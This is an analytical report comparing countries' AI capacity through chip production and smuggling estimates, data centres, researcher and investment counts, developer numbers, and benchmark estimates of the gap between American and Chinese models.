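Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is far wider because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful. Huawei's output will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei will therefore produce below 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or about 6% at most given the uncertainty in both estimates.

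Memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip production. Half of its 2026 chips probably use a slower kind of memory, which is good enough for reading a prompt but slows down writing the answer. Another 430,000 or so are an older model that depends on foreign memory Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Chinese suppliers make enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 of the newest chips. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it also smuggled in ten times its Chinese supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

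The comparison exaggerates the gap for some kinds of work. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but memory speed often limits how fast a model can write a long answer. Huawei's best chip of 2026 may match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar, if Epoch AI's guess of $20,000 for the Huawei chip is right. Huawei also connects 384 chips into a single system, whereas a standard Nvidia rack holds 72. However, the comparison also understates the gap, because weaker software keeps Chinese chips further below their theoretical peak. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) found that only 2 of 22 notable Chinese models had been trained on Chinese chips.

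Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows roughly how much computing power Chinese chips can provide together. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI used satellite images to judge when each building opened, looking for finished cooling towers, signs of spinning fans and parked cars. It estimated the computing power from the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available to Huawei. It expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

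Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2 but could still train a powerful model. At 16-bit precision, its chips have a combined peak of about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If all of them worked on one model for 90 days at a third of that peak, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, 20 times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act sets extra requirements. Real runs might fall well short, because the chips are in several buildings and Huawei's software is less mature. Whether a country can build a dangerous system at all depends on whether it can put together one large enough cluster, so its share of world compute is a poor guide.

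Like Horinger, Zhengzhou has a large site with Chinese chips. Its Sugon 8000, China's first fully homegrown cluster of 100,000 AI chips, had been running for more than a month by late August 2026, according to *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. If each chip were as powerful as Huawei's newest, which is about half as powerful as an H100, the cluster would equal 50,000 H100s. The article also describes electricity as America's weak point, and it is more optimistic about China's chances than chip counts suggest.

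### Smuggled chips

Some of China's best AI chips are smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute.

The figure combines an estimate of the chips that leave legitimate supply chains with an estimate of those that reach buyers in China. For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations alleging that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. It then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undiscovered smuggling. It thinks about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, though the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The resulting median estimate is 530,000.

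The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, and allows for buyers who don't use dealers. Its median is 700,000, with an even wider range. Journalists can find the dealers because selling the chips is legal inside China.

The two methods roughly agree, but almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion comes from two cases. One involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors have charged. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The evidence about Megaspeed comes from Bloomberg, which found tens of thousands fewer chips in the company's Malaysian data centres than it had imported. If most of the missing chips never reached China, the first estimate would fall considerably.

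Trade records provide some independent evidence of chip smuggling to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. Smuggling cases have continued into 2026. AFP's *Taiwan raids tech firms in China AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) describes raids over servers with Nvidia chips that had gone to mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau.

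Even the highest plausible estimate of chip smuggling wouldn't change the ranking of countries. At the end of 2025, China had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Adding 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings its share of the world total to 7–8%, and adding 1.6 million brings it to 14%. Smuggling could still matter a great deal to an individual developer, since 660,000 H100-equivalents is about as many as xAI had at the time.

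### The Gulf states: location against ownership

In May 2025, China had 15% of the computing performance on Epoch AI's cluster list, and all countries other than China and the United States together had about 10%. Some published rankings of countries by AI compute put the United Arab Emirates second, ahead of China, so they must be counting data centres that haven't been built yet.

The Emirates can appear so high because the same list includes planned sites. Epoch AI lists a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, with about 20 million H100-equivalents, and a 1-gigawatt site called Stargate UAE, planned for 2029, with 2.5 million. Together they would have more AI compute than manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI based these figures on little more than the announced power supply and the expected completion date. Stargate UAE is also part of the larger campus,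 so a ranking that adds the two may count some of the same chips twice.

Saudi Arabia's largest projects in that list were also still plans. The Saudi company Humain has announced up to 500 megawatts of data centres, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, roughly half of what Horinger has now. Another company, DataVolt, plans a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Neom, with the first part due in 2028. War may delay such projects. In April 2026, Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

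If the Abu Dhabi campus goes ahead, it will be hard to assign to one country. The Emirati company G42 is to build it and run it with several American companies, and OpenAI is to use Stargate UAE. The campus would raise the Emirates' total in a count by location and the United States' total in a count by user. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish where a company has its headquarters from where production takes place, and warn that neither alone gives a government control. In the AI supply chain they mapped, for example, Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland.

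American officials could refuse licences to send more chips to Abu Dhabi, Emirati authorities could cut the power there, and OpenAI's managers would decide what to train. A dangerous system that OpenAI trained there would count as American, but people in the Emirates would be best placed to switch it off quickly.

### What the counts leave out

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, but roughly half of that went to its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. An American share of 72% therefore doesn't mean that 72% of the compute for training frontier systems is in the United States.

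Compute is also more concentrated in American companies than national totals suggest. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as much as all of China. Chinese developers share their country's stock with each other and with other Chinese users of AI chips, so the largest developer probably has much less than OpenAI, although chips rented abroad make up some of the difference. Developers can also gain compute without any chips being moved, as when xAI agreed in 2026 to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic.

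Chip counts also don't measure how well people use the chips. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025 年)* (2025), a report on China's AI data centres, says that some are much busier than others, with particular problems at sites built by local governments and state-owned companies. It also says that training a large model from scratch requires a cluster of at least 10,000 high-end chips, so many small centres can't replace a big one. Good methods can also make up for scarce hardware. China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, but its leading models have trailed American ones by months rather than years, perhaps partly because of distillation.

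Chip counts don't measure how careful developers are. A developer that uses a quarter of its compute for safety research looks the same in customs records and satellite images as one that uses a twentieth. The counts are strong evidence that American developers can train the largest systems and run the most agents, but much weaker evidence about who will lose control of an AI system.

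## Counts of researchers, investment and developers by country

Training AI models takes skilled people and money as well as chips. The United States is far ahead of China in private investment and moderately ahead in the number of important models. But China now ranks first in the longest-running count of top AI researchers.

### How the researcher counts work

The think tank MacroPolo counted researchers with papers at NeurIPS, an annual conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. Its first count covered the 2019 conference. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covers the 2022 conference and uses that year's authors as a stand-in for the top fifth of AI researchers. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, staff drew a random sample of 186 papers and looked up all 867 authors on LinkedIn and personal websites. They recorded where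 each author took a first degree, went to graduate school and worked, and where their employer was headquartered. The margin of error was about 7 percentage points.

MacroPolo closed in 2025, and two groups have since repeated its analysis for the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* covers more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors. Its data come from career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the site that handles NeurIPS submissions (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The Economist instead randomly sampled 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors.

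| Conference and count | First degree in China | Works in China | Works in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025, The Economist | About 50% | 37% | 32% |
| 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 57% | 41% | 34% |

In both 2025 counts, China leads as the place where authors work, but the counts differ on how many authors began there. Carnegie's sample is larger but not necessarily better, because it includes only people with complete profiles, who may differ from the rest. Carnegie also gives a slightly different split for 2022, with 46% in the United States and 27% in China. Such differences are too small to explain the change since then.

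### Nationality, training and workplace

These counts use the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for nationality, so a Chinese citizen who took a first degree in Boston counts as American. Yang Zhilin took a first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, then returned to China and founded Moonshot. Yang therefore counts as Chinese by origin and workplace but American by graduate training.

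The rankings by origin and by workplace differ because so many researchers move. In Carnegie's 2025 data, 57% of authors began in China and 69% of those work there, or 39% of all authors. In total, 41% of authors work in China, so nearly all of its researchers began there. Only 13% of authors began in the United States and 89% of those work there, or just under 12% of all authors. In total, 34% of authors work in the United States, so about two-thirds of its researchers came from abroad. China loses more researchers than it gains but still has the larger workforce.

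Many of the newcomers to American AI are Chinese. Graduates of Chinese universities made up 38% of top researchers at American organisations in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Carnegie found that their share had risen by 4 points by 2025, while The Economist put it at roughly 35%. On either figure, an American ban on Chinese researchers would seriously damage American AI.

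Top Chinese AI researchers who had already settled in the United States have mostly stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true proportion who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Even a small outflow can matter a great deal, since the ten who went to Chinese institutions included Yang, another company founder, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors.

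The study can't show how many students never came to the United States. Carnegie found that the share of Chinese-origin authors who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025, and attributed this to a better job market there and stricter American visa rules. DeepSeek shows what a developer can do with mostly local researchers. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of 271 of the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's main papers and found that 145 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. American visa policy probably affects how fast American developers advance more than whether China can build a frontier system.

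Wider counts give different rankings. Stanford HAI reports 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, more than four times as many as in second-placed India, but the underlying database leaves out China. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) gives a publication-based count of 52,000 AI researchers in China in 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015. That is less than a quarter of Stanford's US figure, yet City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites the data company Digital Science as finding more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined. These totals differ mainly in who counts as an AI researcher, so one country's figure can't be meaningfully compared with another's from a different source.

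For frontier systems, the NeurIPS counts have a more serious weakness. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while much of the best American talent works in secretive companies that publish little. Google ranked first in the 2022 count. By 2025 the top three were Peking University, Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST, none of which is a leading developer of frontier systems. China's lead of 41% to 34% therefore doesn't show that it leads in the skills that matter most for building a dangerous system.

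### Models and money

Stanford HAI counts 50 notable American models in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones. South Korea had 5, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had 1 each. The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models that advanced the state of the art, had historical significance or attracted many citations. The count doesn't measure how dangerous the models are, and it gives a minor model the same weight as the best one.

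The gap in private investment is far larger. In 2025, private AI investment came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to Stanford HAI. These figures cover financing rounds, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million, and they leave out much of the money that pays for Chinese AI.

The private investment figures leave out government money in both countries. Chinese government guidance funds, which invest for profit but also to serve official priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of about $8 billion a year. Adding that average to China's private total for 2025 would still leave American private investment 14 times as large, though the funds probably spent more in later years. The Chinese government also announced a $138 billion fund for AI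 and other advanced technologies in March 2025. Stanford HAI puts American federal AI contracts and grants at only about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024.

The larger omission is what established companies spend from their own revenue or borrowing. Alibaba and Google can build a data centre without a financing round. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as the year before. Rhodium puts China's build-out at 15–20% of the American level, so the American build-out is five to seven times as large. That ratio is a much better guide to the two countries' resources than 23 to 1.

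Chinese developers may struggle to keep this up. Revenue from the 13 companies' AI labs covers less than 8% of the planned spending, and DeepSeek's founder has said the company can't afford to train the largest models. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department also tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot has warned that the time between major releases could stretch from six months to more than a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

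### A few large developers or many smaller ones

Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the only real contenders at the American frontier, while dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models. One of these companies is Meituan, a food-delivery company, which trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips and released it in June 2026. Within weeks it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

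The contrast is weaker in Stanford HAI's model counts. China has a longer list of developers, but Alibaba made 11 notable models in 2025, or 37% of the Chinese total, which is close to OpenAI's share of the American total (19 models, or 38%). No other Chinese organisation made more than four.

Gul sees China's large number of developers as a strength because if one company fails commercially, others carry on. But having more developers also means there are more places where a safeguard could fail. Suppose, hypothetically, that three American developers each have a 5% chance of a serious safeguard failure and twelve Chinese developers each have a 2% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 14% in the United States (1 − 0.95³) and 22% in China (1 − 0.98¹²), even though each Chinese developer is safer.

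That sum counts only developers whose systems could cause a catastrophe. Most of the Chinese companies on Gul's list probably lack the compute to train a system near the frontier, and if only three of the twelve could, the Chinese figure falls to about 6%. Tighter finances and chip supplies may shrink the group further. The number of developers that could lose control of a dangerous system may therefore be no larger in China than in the United States. Misuse is different, because a weaker model can still help an attacker and each company that releases open weights decides for itself what is safe to publish.

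A concentrated industry is easier to oversee. A regulator can place inspectors in three companies, but it might not think to watch a food-delivery business until that business has released a model. A government can also act quickly against a single developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

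Concentrating AI development in a few large companies makes oversight easier only if the government is willing to oversee them. Large developers can also be harder to control, because they can afford lobbyists and their government may depend on their products. Each runs more powerful systems than a smaller company could, so a failure at one of three American developers might do more damage than a failure at one of many Chinese ones.

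### Developers outside the United States and China

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and describe all other countries as dependent to varying degrees. The cost of working at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so a country that wanted to keep its place would have to multiply its spending by 8 to 43 over three years.

| Country | AI authors and inventors | Private AI investment in 2025 | Notable models in 2025 |
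|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 34,370 | $5.9 billion | 1 |
| France | 18,820 | $4.4 billion | 1 |
| Canada | 31,450 | $4.3 billion | 1 |
| Israel | 5,190 | $3.6 billion | – |
| South Korea | 5,960 | $1.8 billion | 5 |
| Japan | 6,280 | $1.1 billion | – |
| India | 50,460 | $4.1 billion | – |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | – | – |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | $2.0 billion | – |

The figures are from Stanford HAI, and a dash means its chart doesn't list the country. The investment column adds up to about $27 billion, less than the $40 billion OpenAI raised in a single round in March 2025.

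Few estimates exist of how many months these countries' models trail the American frontier, but their open-weight models give a rough lower bound. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so an open-weight model from any other country in the table trails the frontier by at least as much as the best Chinese ones. For most of these countries, a lag of a year or more is a reasonable but rough guess.

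**Britain** is at or near the frontier if Google DeepMind counts as British. Without it, no British developer of general-purpose models comes close, although Britain has more private investment than any other country in the table and the largest public commitments to AI in Europe. It has the researchers but lacks a large British-owned developer and the compute to support one.

**France** has Mistral, the best-known independent developer in Europe. Its annualised revenue was about $400 million in Stanford HAI's latest figures, compared with $25 billion for OpenAI, so it can't pay for training runs as large as OpenAI's. Its open-weight models trail the leading Chinese ones. Mistral is still one of the companies outside the United States and China most likely to catch up if training became much cheaper.

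**Canada** has strong universities and Cohere, a Toronto company that makes models for businesses. But there are much richer employers in the neighboring United States, and more AI researchers now leave Canada than arrive. Cohere has concentrated on models that companies can run cheaply, and it seems likely to lag the frontier by a year or more.

**Israel** has a lot of AI talent for its size, with 52 authors and inventors per 100,000 people, and a large cybersecurity industry. AI21 Labs has trained language models there, but none near the frontier, which Israel too probably trails by more than a year. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, opened offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Because the company is secretive, outside estimates of Israel's position could be wrong.

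**South Korea** has the strongest record of the nine if Google DeepMind counts as American. LG AI Research made four of the country's five notable models, KAIST ranks third at NeurIPS, and 77% of Korean-origin authors stay in the country. Korean companies also make much of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. South Korea is mainly short of private investment and compute. Its models are behind the best Chinese ones, but it has more developers that could narrow the gap than most countries in the table.

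**Japan** is wealthy and industrialised but attracted only $1.1 billion of private AI investment in 2025. Some Japanese capital goes to American developers instead. SoftBank, for example, is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's huge data centre project. Japanese companies such as Sakana AI have produced interesting research but not a competitive general model, and they are probably well over a year behind the frontier.

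**India** has more AI authors and inventors than any other country in the table. It also has the largest net outflow of them in Stanford HAI's data, and no Indian institution is among the top 30 at NeurIPS. American companies are investing heavily in Indian data centres, but this investment doesn't create an Indian frontier developer. Models from companies such as Sarvam AI work well in Indian languages but probably trail the frontier by more than a year in general ability.

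**The United Arab Emirates** has state money, planned data centres and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon models, though these trail the leading Chinese open-weight models. AI World also highlights the performance of Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence at NeurIPS 2025. The country has few researchers and depends on American chips. In 2025 the university built K2 Think, a reasoning model, on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5, so even a strong Emirati model may be partly Chinese.

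**Saudi Arabia** has few researchers and little record of training large models from scratch. Its state-backed company Humain has money, a $5 billion agreement with Amazon and a family of Arabic models called ALLaM. Saudi models are probably the furthest behind among the nine countries, although much depends on how many American chips the country can buy.

None of these countries looks likely to build the first catastrophically capable system, except Britain if Google DeepMind counts as British. A group in any of them could still remove the safeguards from a Chinese or American open-weight model, which costs far less than training one.

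### Where safety researchers work

Every tracker above counts researchers who make models more capable the same as those who look for ways to control them. A country with more researchers is more likely to be able to build a dangerous system, but their effect on safeguards depends on what they work on and whether their employers listen to them.

China ranks first on one measure of safety work, the number of papers on responsible AI. Its researchers published 812 in 2025, compared with 394 from the United States, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, which draws on the Stanford index. However, responsible AI includes fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions. A paper on bias in loan applications, for example, does little to stop a system from escaping its developer's control. The count also excludes work that companies keep private or publish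 outside conferences.

The best-known groups that study catastrophic risk are mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. OpenAI and Anthropic have safety teams in San Francisco, and the independent groups METR and Redwood Research are in Berkeley. Google DeepMind's head office, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are in London. Canada has LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal. Chinese groups include Concordia AI in Beijing and teams at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This list favours organisations that publish in English, so it may well understate the Chinese share. It still suggests that Britain matters more for safety research than its single notable model would imply.

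Safety researchers can also examine systems from other countries. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July 2026. On 23 July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The testers could warn people about what they found, but only Moonshot or the Chinese authorities could have withheld the weights.

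## Benchmark measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, measure what AI models can do rather than the chips, money and researchers used to build them. They are the most direct public evidence of how close each country is to building a dangerous system, but in 2026 they supported very different accounts of the gap between American and Chinese models. In April, CAISI estimated that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the American frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* described the gap between the two countries' best models as "effectively closed".

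### Putting many tests on one scale

Average test scores can mislead because tests differ in difficulty and few models take all of them. A model that took only easy tests would look better than a stronger one that took hard tests. CAISI and Epoch AI both address this with *item response theory*, a method from psychological testing that simultaneously estimates the ability of each test-taker (here, each AI model) and the difficulty of each question.

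CAISI (2026) used the simplest version of the method to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model has one capability, each task has one difficulty, and on CAISI's scale

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − capability) / 400))**

A model therefore succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI chose the values of capability and difficulty that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It weighted five fields equally (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and weighted the benchmarks within each field equally.

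On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the *odds* of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 1260 and DeepSeek V4 about 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). Given the margins of error on the two scores, the true figure could be from about 11 to 18.

Having 14 times the odds of solving a task gives GPT-5.5 a much larger lead in success rate on hard tasks than on easy ones, but it doesn't mean GPT-5.5 solves 14 times as many tasks. If DeepSeek V4 has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 61% chance. If DeepSeek V4's chance is 50%, GPT-5.5's is 93%, and if it is 90%, GPT-5.5's is 99%.

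The Epoch Capabilities Index is calculated from models' overall benchmark scores, not their results on individual tasks. As scaling01 explains, the index describes each benchmark with two numbers, the capability a model needs to score 50% and how steeply scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point on this scale represents a much larger difference in capability than one point on CAISI's. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by about 9 points on Epoch AI's index and by 460 on CAISI's scale.

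### From points to months

Epoch AI calculates the lag from scores by taking the best Chinese model available on a given day and finding the last time the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. By this measure, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The lag was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

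Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's data. The American frontier had passed that level on 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 158.6, so Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the day of its release. The lag then grew by a day every day, reaching 5.3 months by mid-August, because no newer Chinese model had scored higher. On the same data, the Chinese lag moved between about four and eight months from January to mid-August. The measured lag is much lower on the day of a big Chinese release than on the day before.

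A lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Kimi K3 scored about 5 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best model in the data. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, gaining 5 points takes a little over four months, compared with about ten months at the earlier rate of 6 points a year. If progress speeds up while the lag in months stays the same, the capability gap between the two countries' models grows.

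### DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

CAISI's figure of eight months comes from matching DeepSeek V4 to GPT-5, which was about eight months old in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results, however, put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition maths, public) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
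| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek V4 scores close to Opus 4.6 on the three public tests and beats it in mathematics. It scores 16 or 17 points lower on the two tests that developers can't easily access.

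Z.ai released GLM-5.2 two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. That is two months shorter than the lag for DeepSeek V4, but differences of a month or two between such estimates mean little. The two models' scores are very similar. GLM-5.2 got 42% on PortBench against DeepSeek V4's 44%, 75% against 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, and 91% against 90% on GPQA Diamond. The results CAISI listed for GLM-5.2 also don't include a test of abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 had done badly.

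The measured gap also depends on which Chinese model is used. Epoch AI agrees with CAISI that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, but it gives a slightly higher score to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier. With Kimi K2.6's score, Epoch AI's rule puts the best Chinese model about five months behind in late April, rather than eight. The two Chinese models' margins of error overlap, so it isn't certain which was better.

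### How "eight months behind" and "effectively closed" fit together

Stanford's conclusion relies on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points. On Arena's scale, as on CAISI's, every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, but Arena's odds are of winning a vote. A 39-point lead gives odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, so the American model wins about 56% of comparisons.

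Many people ask chatbots for advice, explanations or short pieces of writing, and once two models both do this well, users' votes between them depend largely on tone and layout. CAISI's suite includes tasks that even the best models often fail, which leaves more room for a stronger model to score higher. A Chinese model can therefore be nearly as pleasant to use as the best American one and still be eight months behind on the difficult work that matters more for catastrophic risk.

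Percentages make the gap look even smaller, but they depend on the arbitrary zero point of Arena scores. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives the American lead in the Stanford index as 2.7%, or 39 points on scores of around 1,450. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the lead to 1.6% without changing any votes.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%. The trend suggests that Chinese models were catching up on the tests Bloomberg Intelligence used, but a 3% gap could represent anywhere from a few weeks of progress to most of a year.

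Kimi K3 intensified the dispute in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see. In a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute rejected the "conventional wisdom" that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

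scaling01 examined the claim by measuring Kimi K3 on two indexes. On the one from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch AI's, using preliminary results, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. At the time, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 was strong at these but did worse at research-level mathematics, where it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had hardly any advanced mathematics and no tests of hacking, biology or chemistry. Even on that list, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12.

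### Objections to CAISI's tests

Critics of the DeepSeek evaluation objected to the private tests in particular. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular thread on the forum Hacker News that called the evaluation a "hit piece". CAISI hadn't published a detailed description of PortBench and outsiders can't rerun it, so they have to trust that the tasks are fair and that CAISI ran the Chinese model properly.

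CAISI is also part of the US Commerce Department, which restricts chip exports to China and has an interest in showing that the restrictions work. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, did little to ease the suspicion that this interest affects its findings. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* said that the Chinese models lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption", although adoption doesn't measure capability, and warned of risks to American national security.

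DeepSeek V4 was tested on nine benchmarks and trailed GPT-5.5 by far the most on three: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and a hacking test. If CAISI's weights apply to those nine, these three make up half the total, because abstract reasoning and hacking had only one benchmark each. Weighting all nine equally would reduce the share of those three to a third and probably narrow the gap. But it would also give a third of the weight to three mathematics tests that can't show much difference between the models, because both scored at least 96% on them.

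Private tests are useful because the questions and answers to public ones are on the internet, so a model may have seen them in training, and its developer can train it on similar tasks. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. American developers can also train for public tests, but the scores suggest that Chinese developers gain more from doing so.

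CAISI also took steps to be fair. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that the model was running correctly. It tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt written by Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. Not all its findings were unfavourable to Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability.

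The best check on CAISI's eight-month estimate is one from a tester with different interests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that UK AISI put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Neither UK AISI nor Epoch AI is fully independent, since Britain is a close American ally and Epoch AI is American. Still, both suggest that the American lead is real and that CAISI's estimate is at the high end. No comparable Chinese government estimate in months has had the same influence on the debate.

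### Chinese assessments and the autumn of 2026

In early October, several prominent Chinese experts thought the gap was small. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University says in a China Daily article that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind, or about one generation of models. Both figures differ from Epoch AI's estimates, which after 2023 were never above 14 months and rarely below four.

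Others quoted in the article were more guarded. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT, considered Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities and sometimes better in Chinese, but weaker at demanding reasoning and using software tools. CAISI found much the same pattern. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said China still had to catch up in advanced chips and the basic design of AI systems.

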